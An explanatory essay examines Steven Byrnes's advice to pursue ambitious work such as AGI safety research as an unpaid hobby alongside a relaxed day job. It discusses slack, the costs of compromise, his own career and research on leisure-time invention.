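# Steven Byrnes's case for doing important work as a hobby

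## What does Byrnes recommend, and what was he arguing against?

Byrnes's *Changing the world through slack & hobbies* (2022) is a career advice essay for people who want their work to do a great deal of good. He suggests that they consider a pleasant ordinary job that leaves them some energy, spend that energy on a hard problem in their free time, and look for funding only once they have a plan. The hobbies he has in mind are ambitious, unpaid projects that a person keeps up for months or years.

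Steven Byrnes is a physicist in Boston who works on AGI safety, also called alignment. Researchers in this field try to make artificial general intelligence (very capable, general AI systems) do what people intend and not cause a catastrophe. Byrnes approaches the problem by studying the brain's algorithms, and he is a research fellow at the nonprofit Astera. He began working on AGI safety as a hobby in 2019, and it has been his job since March 2021, according to his CV.

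### Three usual routes and a fourth

Byrnes wrote for readers in or near effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to find out what helps others most and then do it. Career advice is one of the movement's main products. He says people in EA mostly talk about three options: direct work, earning to give, and building career capital.

Direct work is a job that itself advances an important cause. In the EA Forum's entry on the term, Leo and Gertler (2021) include jobs in government bodies and for-profit companies as well as charities. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. *How to make a difference*, the current guide from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation close to the movement, defines it more strictly. The job should do no harm and pay more than the person would otherwise have earned, and a large fraction of the extra should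 go to effective organisations. The guide gives the example of a Google engineer on about $250,000 in 2012 who could donate half, roughly the pay of two nonprofit chief executives at the time. Career capital is whatever makes later work more effective. 80,000 Hours' *Find a fulfilling career that does good* lists skills, connections, credentials, character and "runway", which is money to live on while looking for the next thing. Byrnes's own examples are a PhD and teaching oneself machine learning.

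The fourth option, which he thinks people neglect, is to have a job or situation that leaves extra time, energy and freedom to explore whatever seems interesting and important.

From the outside, the fourth option can look just like earning to give, since in both cases the day job may have nothing to do with the cause. But the hobbyist needs a job that leaves time and energy to think in the evenings, so a trading job with brutal hours might be excellent for a donor and useless for a hobbyist. The fourth option is harder to distinguish from building career capital, because a person with a serious hobby learns a lot along the way. But somebody who enrols for a degree has already decided what to learn, and Byrnes is concerned with people who have not yet worked out which question to ask. One commenter preferred to call the approach a typical way into direct work rather than an alternative to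 it. That may well describe where the successful cases end up, but it doesn't help much with the years before the job exists.

Byrnes offers his picture of EA advice as an impression of what people "seem to talk about", with no survey behind it, but it matches the movement's written advice fairly well. An older edition of the career guide, in a file from 80,000 Hours (2023), sorted careers into earning to give, advocacy, research and direct work, followed by a chapter on jobs that put the reader in the best position. That is more or less Byrnes's list, with research and advocacy as separate entries. In the current guide, 80,000 Hours does point out that people can spread neglected ideas alongside almost any job, and gives the example of Rosa Parks, who worked as a seamstress while active in the civil rights movement. For research, though, the guide's summary places the work "either in academia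 or at a nonprofit, think tank, or company", which leaves out unpaid research in the evenings, the case Byrnes cares about most. 80,000 Hours also reworked its advice on career capital and career exploration when it relaunched the guide after his essay came out, so some of what he was complaining about may have changed.

### What slack is

Byrnes uses "slack" without defining it. Many of his readers would have known the term from an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, dated 30 September 2017 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment research first appears. Mowshowitz defined slack as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour.

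The important word there is "binding". *Another look at slack*, a later analysis of the definition, explains it with the old quip that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The law constrains both by closing off an option, but it binds only the poor, because the rich were going to sleep at home anyway. So a constraint binds when it changes what somebody does. A person can escape it if the constraint goes away, if they acquire resources that act as a buffer against it, as a house does in the example, or if they find an option that works around it.

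The same analysis separates slack from freedom. Calling someone unfree usually means that other people have restricted them, but slack also shrinks under commitments a person has chosen, such as raising children. One very tight constraint can leave less slack than a dozen loose ones, and extra resources add none unless they ease the tightest constraint.

Byrnes asks for time, energy and freedom together, so a job that provides two of these can still be unsuitable because it lacks the third. For example, two people might both finish work at five, but if one comes home too exhausted to think, that person can't make good use of the free hours. A pay rise would not help them much, unless it eventually paid for some months off.

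In his essay, Mowshowitz also favors slack because it lets people explore, plan for the long term and turn down a bad trade while they wait for a better one. A student who must have a funded position by September has to take one of the projects on offer, while someone whose rent is already covered can take another year to decide what to work on.

### The students in Boston

Byrnes's essay was prompted by EAGxBoston, an effective altruism conference held from 1 to 3 April 2022. The organisers let students in free and wrote in their announcement, *EAGxBoston 2022*, that they expected the conference to be especially useful for them. About 950 people registered. Byrnes joked that he had talked to what felt like 3,000 undergraduates there, all very enthusiastic and wanting to get into alignment.

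Byrnes noticed that they assumed, without saying so outright, that if they went to graduate school, they should try to get onto a safety-related project under a supervisor who worried about AGI. They would consider that a success. Their other plans were to join an existing safety nonprofit or a mentorship programme, or to get good at machine learning or neuroscience in ways that an employer would recognise, through online courses or jobs in the field. Hardly anyone suggested taking an unrelated job and thinking about the problem after work.

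Byrnes objects to describing a doctoral project of this kind as "winning". It has to advance AGI safety and also satisfy peer reviewers, grant committees and a dissertation committee, and he wants students to see that as a compromise with drawbacks. He doesn't fault people who accept it. Many of the students' plans also depended on acceptance by an admissions office, an employer or the people running a programme, whereas Byrnes's alternative doesn't require anyone's approval until quite late.

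It is hard to say how common the assumption was. Byrnes had one weekend of conversations with students keen enough on the subject to seek him out at a conference, and such students are probably more drawn to official routes than most. Still, his advice is aimed at people who hold the assumption, so it can be useful even if many others don't.

In a footnote, Byrnes extends the complaint to undergraduates. He thought some students were a bit too interested in filling their résumés with as many research internships and good grades in hard classes as possible, and not quite interested enough in keeping the mental space and energy to get absorbed in important questions on their own time. He admits that he did the same thing as an undergraduate. His record is consistent with this, since he graduated from Harvard summa cum laude, in the top 5% of his class, with a degree in physics and mathematics.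 For students still at university, then, the advice is more about keeping some free time each week than about jobs.

### The advice, step by step

The essay opens by discussing careers in general, but Byrnes spells out the procedure only for someone who wants to work on AGI safety.

That person starts by getting a job. It can be "any job whatsoever", though ideally it is pleasant and invigorating, has good work-life balance, and is something the person is really good at. Byrnes doesn't list salary or relevance to AI. He doesn't explain each quality he does list, but presumably skill matters because people who are good at their jobs can keep them with less effort and worry, and an invigorating job helps because people don't need the whole evening to recover from it.

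Byrnes suggests using the free time to start small if the large goal is too daunting. A beginner can write intelligent comments on other people's blog posts about AGI safety, or produce teaching material, and work up from there. Byrnes says this was all he hoped for himself at first. Both tasks are easy to try, and they put the newcomer's thinking in front of people who know the field and may correct it, which reading alone would not do.

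The large goal is to make a plan for solving AGI safety. This is by far the hardest step, and the one Byrnes says least about. He sets no deadline and gives no test for when a plan is good enough to show to a funder, though elsewhere in the essay he urges people to drop projects that are going nowhere. He also accepts that a person may decide, after some thought, that technical research on AGI safety is wrong for them and do something else.

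Money comes last in Byrnes's advice. "When and if" someone has a plan, they can apply for a grant to do independent research (outside any university, company or institute), found an organisation, or join people who share their vision. The students he heard in Boston wanted to secure a position first and expected to find their research question within its limits. Byrnes would have them start with the question, while earning their income from something else. He does not expect the work to remain a hobby for ever, and he moved his own into a paid job about as soon as he could.

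He hedges his advice heavily. He writes that "some people should definitely be doing" doctoral work with a sympathetic supervisor, and he names the alignment researcher Alex Turner's dissertation as great work done that way. He says he is "a huge fan" of the nonprofits, the mentorship programmes and the ordinary ways of learning machine learning. He grants that his own proposal has its own issues and that "in some ways, it's a terrible plan!", and claims only that it deserves "a modicum of consideration". He also reminds readers to consider reversing any advice they get. The idea, familiar on these forums, is that advice often reaches people who need its opposite. A student who has produced nothing in several years of free evenings may need a supervisor and a deadline far more than another year of slack.

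These hedges don't fit well with Byrnes's earlier claim that nearly everyone who ever started something really new did it in their free time before anyone paid them. If that were true, a modicum of consideration would be much too little, and the students at the conference would have been making a serious mistake. But the recommendation doesn't depend on the historical claim. A fourth option is worth adding to the list as long as spare-time work sometimes leads to things that the three usual routes miss, and some people can tell in advance, or find out with little effort, whether they are suited to it.

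### Publication and reception

Byrnes posted *Changing the world through slack & hobbies* on 21 July 2022, first on the EA Forum and ten minutes later on LessWrong. The versions are nearly identical, but on the EA Forum he changed "PI" (principal investigator, the professor who runs a research group) to "professor" or "advisor" after readers asked what it stood for.

The post scored higher on LessWrong, with 272 points in a page copy of 16 July 2026, than on the EA Forum, with 130 in a copy of 27 June 2026. LessWrong also curated the post, which means it went out in the site's newsletter of selected writing, and a recording dated 30 July appeared on the podcast LessWrong (2022) makes from those selections. The curator's reason had more to do with the mood that summer than with careers. Many people felt urgency about AI, the curator wrote, and the community put a lot of pressure on them to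 be "doing something". The curator suspected that this pressure was using up the mental slack people need to notice new angles on the problem.

Most of the comments were friendly, though some readers doubted that slack was the right explanation for success, and one had already tried the plan and given it up. People were still linking to the essay more than two years later. In November 2024, chillphysicsenjoyer's *Doing Research Part-Time is Great* described doing biophysics part-time with a British university group while working a day job in an unrelated field to pay the bills.

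## How could a hobby achieve more than a job?

In *Changing the world through slack & hobbies*, Byrnes grants that a job brings far more time and energy than a hobby does, along with money for resources and other people to share the work. "Nobody is manufacturing integrated circuits in their free time," he writes. Yet he believes that important new work usually starts as a hobby, so he has to explain how people with a few spare hours a week could achieve anything that full-time professionals hadn't already.

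Byrnes's explanation is that "compromises are terrible". Anyone looking for work that is both important and something somebody will pay for right away will usually settle for less of each. A hobbyist can ignore whether anyone will pay. Byrnes compares the advantage of jobs to heavy artillery, which hobbies can make up for with better aim.

### What a compromise costs

Byrnes applies this to a doctoral thesis on AGI safety. The student wants to make AI less dangerous, but the thesis must also appeal to peer reviewers, the committees that will judge the supervisor's next grant application, the student's own examiners and whoever reads the student's CV years later. Any of these people can make a useful topic unattractive. Byrnes thinks the same pressures explain why academics rarely work on what he calls the "weird sci-fi stuff" in the field. That may be so, though some academics presumably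 stayed away because they thought the ideas were wrong or saw no way to test them, and in those cases academia was screening ideas as it should.

Byrnes borrows the general argument from two other essays. In *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AGI safety, discusses donors who want a warm feeling, status among their friends and a better world. Someone who gives $10 million to a breast cancer charity gets a little of each. Yudkowsky suggests they volunteer at a soup kitchen for the warm feeling, get status from something showy, and choose their main donation only by how much good it does. Byrnes's hobbyist separates income and importance in the same way, earning income from a day job and looking for important work to do in the evenings.

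The other essay, 80,000 Hours' *Know what you're optimising for* (2022), is by the careers adviser Alex Lawsen, who also commented on a draft of Byrnes's post. Lawsen imagines a graph of jobs by salary and interest. If most people care equally about both, the jobs that score well on both attract the most competition. He then considers somebody who cares three times as much about interest as about salary. He removes the most sought-after tenth of the jobs, which are out of reach, and then the half that this person likes least. The best remaining jobs are very interesting but pay little, because few other people compete for them. A hobby is the extreme case, with a salary of zero. One of Byrnes's commenters on LessWrong made much the same point about research, saying that people have to invest their own time and money until somebody will pay them, and that this is a big reason why such problems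 are neglected.

Lawsen also says that the argument works when the benefits add up, so that more of one can make up for less of another. It fails when success depends on several factors multiplied together, as in his main example, health, because a very low value for any one of them ruins the result. Research looks more like the second case. A superb choice of problem is worth little to someone who has no time to work on it or lacks the skill to make progress.

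Hobbyists' freedom to choose their work gives them "better aim" only if some of the best problems are ones that nobody will fund yet and that one person can work on with a laptop. Where funders already pay for the most valuable work, taking their money involves hardly any compromise. Hobbyists are also limited to projects that one person can do at home without much equipment.

One reader on the EA Forum concluded instead that grantmakers should pay intelligent people to have free time for whatever they think is useful. These people would have as many hours as a job provides, without having to compromise on what they work on. But choosing them would be difficult, because applicants who have to impress a grantmaker are again trying to satisfy two criteria.

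### Problems without an agreed method

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that AGI safety is the right kind of problem. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), he calls the field preparadigmatic, meaning that researchers lack both the answers and an agreed way of framing the questions. In a settled field, it makes sense for a newcomer to join a group and work through its agenda. But if everyone is confused, the existing agendas are probably inadequate, and the field needs people who aren't committed to them.

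He illustrates the difficulty with a passage from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn about optics before Newton. Each writer had to build the subject again from its foundations, so writers often used their books to address rival schools as much as to study nature. Alignment researchers also have to work hard to explain why they chose their problem and their tools. Wentworth says they need to do this to get useful replies and to get paid. A hobbyist who hopes for a grant therefore has to accept some of the compromise again, although explaining an unusual choice of problem is a smaller sacrifice than choosing a different one.

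Freedom doesn't guarantee originality either. Wentworth quotes another researcher, Adam Shimi, who observed that most people who set out in a direction "no one else has tried" end up taking the most obvious one. Wentworth's remedy is to use knowledge that others in the field lack. He has drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory in his own work. On this view, a background in an unrelated profession could help someone choose a less obvious direction.

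Wentworth, though, is arguing for self-employment rather than a hobby, because he wants to work 40 hours a week as well as have the freedom that Byrnes describes. He wrote on LessWrong and researched some problems about agency before he quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018, and he thinks it helps to ease in this way. But he advises people to plan on going full time by their first grant at the latest, and he received his own first grant about a year after quitting.

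### How much better does the aim have to be?

Byrnes doesn't quantify the tradeoff between having more hours and aiming them better, but an example with invented numbers gives an idea of the scale. Suppose one person has a job that allows 40 hours a week on a problem, and another has a hobby that allows 5. Over five years, the employee puts in 8 times as many hours. For the hobbyist to achieve more, an hour on the hobby must be worth over 8 times as much as an hour in the job.

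If the hobby becomes a full-time job after two years, as roughly happened to Byrnes, the hobbyist's total rises to 2 × 5 + 3 × 40 = 130, and each hour only has to be worth about 1.5 times as much. If this happens only one time in four, the expected total is ¼ × 130 + ¾ × 25 = 51.25, and each hour has to be worth about 3.9 times as much.

| Five years of work | Total (weekly hours × years) | Value per hour needed to match the job |
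|---|---|---|
| Job throughout | 200 | 1 |
| Hobby throughout | 25 | 8 |
| Hobby, then full-time job after two years | 130 | about 1.5 |
| Hobby, with a one-in-four chance of that job | 51.25 | about 3.9 |

The ratio depends heavily on the chance of becoming paid, because well over half of the 51.25 comes from the three paid years, which most of these imaginary hobbyists never get. Doubling that chance to one in two would lower the ratio to about 2.6, and doubling the evening hours to 10 would lower it to about 2.8. Showing the work to people who might fund it could therefore matter as much as finding more evening hours.

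The calculation leaves out any good the day job does and any donations it funds. It also leaves out learning, which probably favours the full-time worker, and projects that need a laboratory or a team, for which evening work could never be enough. It assumes that the employee never moves to a better problem and that the hobbyist's problem stays just as valuable once someone pays for the work. In the best case, which Byrnes hopes is possible, a hobby leads to a new job whose incentives fit the hobbyist's aims perfectly.

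Another assumption is that a tired hour after work is as productive as an hour at a desk. chillphysicsenjoyer, the part-time biophysicist, thinks it may be more productive. They guess that someone working 20% of full-time hours could be 30% to 90% as effective as a full-time researcher, partly because a part-timer can try risky, unfashionable ideas and drop the ones that bore them. Each hour would then be worth 1.5 to 4.5 times as much. Even 4.5 is well short of 8, although it would be enough in the one-in-four case. They also argue that a discovery is so unlikely either way, perhaps 0.001% against 0.1%, that the lost time hardly matters. This is a mistake, at least for readers who want to do the most good they can, because 0.1% is a hundred times 0.001%.

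### Slack, and where the mind goes

Byrnes names three ingredients of a transformative hobby. One is slack, though he wasn't sure whether to list it. The blogger Scott Alexander did some of his best writing during a medical residency, which leaves little free time, and Zvi Mowshowitz kept up his blog while raising children and preparing to launch a startup. Byrnes concludes that time may be the less important part of slack, as long as a person has some free time.

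Alexander's account supports this up to a point. In *Apologia Pro Vita Sua*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, he apologises to people whose requests he had turned down because he was too busy at the hospital, even though he was publishing nearly every day, sometimes at 6,000 words. He thinks he was short of energy or willpower more than time. Writing was "free" for him because it used up neither, but he adds that this didn't make anything else free. His blogging alongside hospital work therefore doesn't show that someone who finds alignment research hard work could fit it around a residency.

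Alexander may also have done much of the thinking earlier. In *Why Do I Suck?*, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, he speculates about why some readers prefer his posts from about 2013 to 2016. One possible reason he gives is that he started Slate Star Codex at 28 with well-developed thoughts on many subjects, then spent some 500 essays explaining them. Busy years can therefore be good for writing up existing ideas even if they aren't good for developing new ones.

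Byrnes's own last job is a better example of the difference between time and attention. He sometimes worked on lidar, a laser sensor, for self-driving cars, and sometimes on military navigation algorithms. He believed in the lidar project and sometimes felt that its success depended on how hard he worked. During those periods he thought about lidar at night and in the shower, and his AGI safety hobby slowed down. He was never very passionate about the navigation algorithms, so when he worked on them his mind was free for AGI safety and he made faster progress on it.

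He connects this to *The Top Idea in Your Mind*, an essay by the investor and programmer Paul Graham (2010). Graham proposes that most people have one idea at a time that their thoughts drift to, and that this idea gets nearly all the benefit of the thinking they do without trying. He noticed this while raising money, which occupied his mind far beyond the hours he spent in meetings. He says people can't directly choose where their thoughts drift, but they can choose their situations, and they should look for ones "where the most urgent problems are ones you want to think about".

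Read plainly, that is advice to make the important problem one's job. The hobbyist has a second-best arrangement, a job with no problem urgent enough to compete with the important one. But Graham considers money one of the worst distractions, and he has heard professors complain that they have become fundraisers who do a little research on the side. A dull job with a reliable salary could leave more room for thought than a series of short grants.

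This makes the day job harder to choose. Byrnes recommends an invigorating one, but an invigorating job can easily become the top idea in a person's mind. People who care most about doing good will also tend to get absorbed in a job that does some good, as he did with lidar, so they can't just add a hobby to direct work and expect to do both well.

### The ingredient with no name

Many people with slack use it to watch television, host parties or build model ships. Byrnes has no objection to that, but he can't explain why a few people do important work instead. He lists whatever sets them apart as a second ingredient, "???", and guesses that it involves motivation, skills and interests.

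This is a serious gap in the advice. People can get slack by changing jobs or spending less, but they have no way to acquire an ingredient that nobody can identify. If it is rare, most people who take the easy job will have a pleasant life but do no research, and the one-in-four chance in the sum above would be far too high for them.

A comment by Kaj Sotala under Alexander's apology suggests that the missing ingredient may be wanting to do the work. Sotala described a model in which people see tasks either as things they want to do, which restore willpower, or as things they should do, which use it up. If that is right, slack helps most when someone already wants to work on the problem. A student who works on AGI safety mainly from a sense of duty might do better in a job with colleagues and deadlines, while one who keeps returning to the problem unasked has some evidence of wanting to work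 on it.

### Freedom to stop

The third ingredient is willingness to pivot, or to drop one project for another. Yudkowsky was absorbed in nanotechnology before he turned to AGI and later to its safety. Nate Soares spent a decade thinking about governance and institutions before he became an alignment researcher. AGI safety was Byrnes's fifth ambitious, multi-year hobby. Pivoting matters to the argument about aim because people seldom pick the best target first, and an employee usually needs permission to change it.

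A draft reader objected that side projects "often have very unclear failure conditions", because the hobbyist is never trying that hard and so a lack of success always seems excusable. The reader knew several people who had put huge amounts of time into projects that were making no progress, and suspected that if they had worked on them full-time, they would have correctly given up and tried something else.

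Byrnes says hobbyists owe nobody anything and can switch to something totally different at any time, which he considers one of the main attractions of hobbies. He adds that he spent 15 years building expertise in physics that is now irrelevant to his life.

The reply shows that stopping is easy, but the reader was worried about people who don't notice that they should stop. Freedom doesn't help with that, and it may make things worse, since an employee with a failing project will eventually hear about it from a manager or a funder. The slow pace also makes failure harder to recognize. A year at five hours a week is 260 hours, or six and a half weeks of full-time work. Few people would abandon a research project that soon, so a hobbyist with nothing to show for a year has a valid excuse.

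A hobbyist can also stop too easily. In *On Independent Research*, the writer Venkatesh Rao recalls that after leaving institutional work he paid for his own copy of the technical software Matlab and went through "dozens of false starts" without developing any idea even to the level of a bad conference paper. He had no trouble pivoting, but he lacked time. His quickest conference paper had taken at least six months, and six months of full-time work would take about four years at five hours a week.

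As a remedy, Rao's conference paper suggests choosing a standard in advance and checking the work against it. Wentworth recommends two questions from the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in the field, and how are you going to solve them? A hobbyist who still can't answer the second after a year or two has a reason, independent of results, to change direction. But it is easy to be lenient with oneself, and *hitchhikers guide to research* (2025) warns that inexperienced people who work without a mentor or peers are more likely to get things wrong and become cranks. One of Byrnes's readers proposed a chat group where people with side projects could find collaborators and hold each other accountable. Its members could tell hobbyists when a project wasn't making progress, though the hobbyists would still be free to ignore them.

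## Do Byrnes's career, his examples and other studies bear him out?

Byrnes supports his advice with two stories from his own life, a short list of other people's hobbies and a sweeping claim about how new things start. He tells his own stories in some detail and describes each hobby on the list in a sentence or two.

### Solar cells

Byrnes wanted to invent better solar cells, so he chose physics as an undergraduate in 2003 and then picked a graduate school with an unusual amount of solar research. In *Changing the world through slack & hobbies*, he compares his official work there with what he did on the side.

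Officially, he worked in four laboratories. The first two did fashionable physics with some connection to solar cells. The two papers he co-authored there had about 1,400 and 500 citations when he wrote the essay, but he says the projects had no chance of making practical cells cheaper or better. He chose the third laboratory because he liked the professor, though it didn't work on solar cells. He was also a visiting student in a fourth, whose solar research did look useful, but the work was a terrible match for his skills and inclinations.

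In his free time, during or after graduate school, Byrnes tidied up and documented some of his optical simulation code and put it on GitHub. Many people have since told him they use it to understand and design solar cells, including researchers from at least two solar companies. He also put explanatory diagrams on Wikipedia and enjoys finding them in other people's books and talks. He rates these hobbies above his academic work, though they did little or nothing for his academic career.

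This comparison is better than most career anecdotes because the same person was pursuing the same goal in roughly the same years. But Byrnes judges both sides himself, and by practical use, which favours a software tool over basic physics. People who use his code write to tell him, but he might never hear about it if one of the roughly 1,900 papers that cite his work eventually led to a better cell. The hobby also benefited from the official work, since graduate school was teaching him the physics.

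One project was partly university work and partly a hobby. Byrnes had outside funding that didn't tie him to his professor's grants, and in his free time he thought of a solar cell project that might have been practical. He found collaborators and they published a paper, but nothing came of it, partly because the patent office rejected their application. Byrnes counts this as a near miss for free-time work. It also suggests that a student with independent funding can have some of a hobbyist's freedom without leaving the university.

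### From hobby to grant

Byrnes took up AGI safety as a hobby in 2019, just after finishing another one. He had a full-time job and two young children, and he read and wrote on LessWrong in whatever time was left. He found this very frustrating and immediately started looking for ways to do the work as a job. Graduate school and the existing safety jobs were unattractive because he had high living expenses and didn't want to leave Boston. He also considered slightly relevant projects at his own company, such as joining colleagues who were studying uncertainty in machine learning with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, but he dropped all of these ideas.

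Byrnes's writing went in one odd direction until he lost interest, then in another, for which he taught himself neuroscience. In early 2021 he got a grant to work full-time for a year. Announcing it on LessWrong, he wrote that it had come "out of the blue" and thanked the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations, and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all the money goes.

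Byrnes already had a research proposal on the brain's algorithms when the money arrived, which fits his advice. But he hadn't chosen that order, because in 2019 he would have taken a suitable job if he had found one. He was glad only afterwards that he hadn't. He now believes he did "dramatically better" by blogging than he would have done in an institution. Nobody can check this, though it's plausible that a project on machine learning uncertainty would have left him less room to move into neuroscience.

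He was also lucky in his funder. One commenter welcomed him to the "small family of people funded by Beth" and remarked on how different their projects were. Without a funder of such broad tastes, someone with an equally good plan might have remained a hobbyist.

The job has lasted. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes thanks Astera and its funder, Jed McCaleb, for supporting him since August 2022, three months after he finished a 15-post introduction to the safety of brain-like AGI. He spent 2025 trying to turn his neuroscience into a method of alignment, which he compares to wading through waist-deep mud. His two rough plans were to give an AI particular desires, such as wanting to follow the law, and to build in something like human social instincts. He thought both had severe problems that might have no solution, but he planned to keep trying in 2026. His LessWrong profile lists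 19 posts between January and August 2026, including long notes on the social instincts approach.

Byrnes's career is good evidence that a hobby can become a lasting research job, but it is harder to say whether the work is as important as he hopes. He guesses that large language models will stop improving before they reach what he calls AGI, and that a method closer to the brain's will take over. In December 2025 he admitted that they hadn't plateaued yet, and they have kept improving since. If he is wrong, much of his work may matter less, although he also defends it as a hedge in case other researchers have bet on the wrong kind of AI. There is no agreed way yet to judge the research, and he remarks that nearly everyone in the field thinks many of their colleagues' projects would make things worse if they succeeded.

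### Other people's hobbies

Byrnes says he listed his other examples "off the top of my head", and he hedges several of them. One that fits well is GiveWell, which looks for the most effective charities. Its founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, worked at a hedge fund, where they and some colleagues pooled money and investigated where to donate it, "presumably in their free time". This project became a full-time job. However, Byrnes recommends having a relaxed employer, and a hedge fund is not an obvious example of one.

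David Denkenberger was a professor of mechanical engineering who got curious about how people could eat during a nuclear winter. He looked into it in his free time and now leads ALLFED, a nonprofit that works on the problem. Byrnes qualifies this story with "as I understand it", but Denkenberger commented to thank him for the mention and didn't dispute the story.

Byrnes's next example is Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He is "hazy on the details", but he believes they developed much of their thinking about superintelligence on online mailing lists, and he doubts that anyone paid them to do it. One reader recalled Yudkowsky writing, probably on one of these lists, that he didn't have time to be a teenager. If so, he had little slack, even if nobody was paying him.

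The computer scientist Stuart Russell got interested in AGI safety during a sabbatical. Universities normally keep paying professors on sabbatical, so Russell had freedom to explore but wasn't working unpaid. His case fits Byrnes's description of having extra time and energy, but not Byrnes's claim that really new things nearly always start in unpaid free time.

### The hobbies nobody counts

Even if every example fitted, the list would still include only successes. People have heard of GiveWell because it grew. If two other hedge fund employees had run a similar club for five years and then lost interest, nobody would mention them in an essay.

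Byrnes's claim is about how often new things began as hobbies, but a reader choosing a career needs to know how often hobbies lead to new things. The two rates can be very different. Suppose 1,000 people have ambitious hobbies and 10 of them start something new, while 100 people have jobs meant for starting new things and 2 of them do. Then 10 of the 12 new things, or 83%, began as hobbies, even though a hobbyist had only a 1% chance of starting one and an employee had a 2% chance.

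Byrnes later made something like a small count of his own, though unintentionally. *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* (2025), which links to the hobbies essay, offered readers ten research tasks that he was unlikely to get to soon. He had chosen them to be "hobby-compatible", so none required a neuroscience laboratory. He wrote that he didn't expect anything to come of it. By September 2026 he had marked one task as resolved. It was a pair of small maths problems about heritability, which he had listed among the relatively straightforward tasks and which commenters had helped with.

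One out of ten is more than he expected, since he had guessed that anyone with the initiative and ability to solve the problems would already have their own projects. But probably few people saw the post, and the problems were his rather than ones the readers had chosen.

*Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products* (2012) gives a much larger count. Eric von Hippel, Jeroen de Jong and Stephen Flowers surveyed a representative sample of 1,173 British adults and found that 6.1% had created or modified a consumer product, which would be nearly 2.9 million people nationally. But they also found that only 17% of the innovations spread to anyone else. The rest may have been useful to the people who made them, but Byrnes is writing for people who want to affect people outside their own household.

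### Where inventors get their ideas

The claim about new things is easier to test for inventions. *What Inspires Leisure Time Invention?* (Davis, Davis and Hoisl, 2009) used a survey of inventors living in Germany. The survey team selected 10,500 European patents with priority dates from 1993 to 1997, deliberately including more of the potentially important ones, and wrote to the first inventor named on each. They got 3,346 replies (32%). Only 6% of the inventions came from an idea the inventor had in leisure time, and these ideas were less likely to be developed further in a research project (64% against 83%).

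This count includes any idea that came to somebody away from work, even if the problem came from their job, which in one way inflates the figure for leisure. Davis and colleagues give the example of Art Fry of the manufacturer 3M, who had been looking for a use for a colleague's weak adhesive. During a church sermon he realised that it could hold paper markers in a hymn book, which led to the Post-it note. Fry had the idea in his free time, but not through a hobby of the kind Byrnes has in mind.

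In another of their examples, the physicists Bednorz and Müller tested over 200 combinations of ceramic oxides in their leisure time at IBM in Zurich, looking for materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures. They kept the work secret because the idea went against the scientific consensus and they feared their employer would disapprove. The record had stood at 23.2 degrees above absolute zero since 1973, and they raised it to about 30, which won them a Nobel Prize. The example strongly supports Byrnes because they avoided a compromise with their employer, although they did use its laboratory and materials.

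So "nearly always" is far from true of patented inventions. The result doesn't settle whether it is true of the rare things that Byrnes would call really new, because most of the inventors were employees and a patent can cover a modest improvement. Davis and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that lone inventors' work varies more in value and is more likely to produce a breakthrough, and they leave open whether leisure-time ideas are similar.

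Their other findings are more encouraging for someone doing alignment research at home. Ideas were about 2 percentage points more likely to come from leisure time in fields where inventors mostly recombine existing knowledge, such as instruments and consumer goods, than in fields where they need experiments, such as chemicals and pharmaceuticals. This difference was only weakly significant, but the published version, *Leisure Time Invention* (2013), also reports that such conceptual problems suit leisure time better. Leisure ideas were about 3 points more likely when the inventor had valued talking to people from other organisations nearby, and about 3 points less likely when nearby colleagues had been important. Byrnes was working on a conceptual problem and discussing it with strangers on LessWrong, so his hobby had both advantages. The inventors' earlier record, measured by patent citations,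 made no significant difference.

Sichel and von Hippel (2021) estimated that American households' investment in research and development in 2017 was over 11% of what private businesses funded, and about half of what businesses spent on developing new products for consumers. These figures measure effort rather than results. They suggest that free-time invention is substantial, particularly for things people use at home, though businesses still invest far more overall.

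### More free time, more projects

None of these figures shows whether people would produce more if they had more slack. *Slack Time and Innovation* (Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues, 2018) looked for this effect in college holidays. It used the holiday dates of 200 leading colleges and data on 165,410 projects that people across the United States launched on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter between April 2009 and April 2015. It compared each city's projects in holiday weeks with those in other weeks, allowing for differences between cities and changes over time.

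Holiday weeks brought up to 45% more projects. There are good reasons to think the free time caused this. When engineering schools were on holiday, cities had more technology projects but no more art projects, and the pattern reversed when art schools were on holiday. Snow closures, which students can't plan for, also increased the number of projects.

There were more projects at the very bottom and near the top in money raised, and fewer in between. Agrawal and colleagues' explanation is that when people have fewer competing uses for their time, they pursue ideas they would otherwise have rejected, but also put more effort into the good ones. The total increase in the upper half of their 15 value groups was over three times the increase in the lowest group, so the extra time didn't only produce poor projects. After Kickstarter tightened its rules for two categories, the share of top projects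 launched there during holidays rose. A hobbyist with no such rules would have to screen ideas alone.

However, the students had whole weeks free, and Agrawal and colleagues stress that long, continuous blocks of time matter for ambitious projects. Byrnes had odd moments between work and children. It's also unclear how much of the students' free time went into creative work. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues argued that holidays helped with mundane jobs like planning and promoting a campaign, though they didn't rule out a benefit to creativity. Kickstarter projects also have to attract money from the public within weeks, whereas Byrnes recommends hobbies because they don't have to appeal to anyone who pays.

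### Keeping the day job

The last step of Byrnes's advice, turning the hobby into a job once there is a plan, resembles starting a company on the side. Steve Wozniak stayed at Hewlett-Packard long after co-founding Apple. But in 1997 only 20% of the chief executives on *Inc.* magazine's list of the 500 fastest-growing private companies said they had kept a paid job long after founding their companies. Raffiee and Feng (2014) cite both facts in *Should I Quit My Day Job?* and ask whether businesses that start this way last longer.

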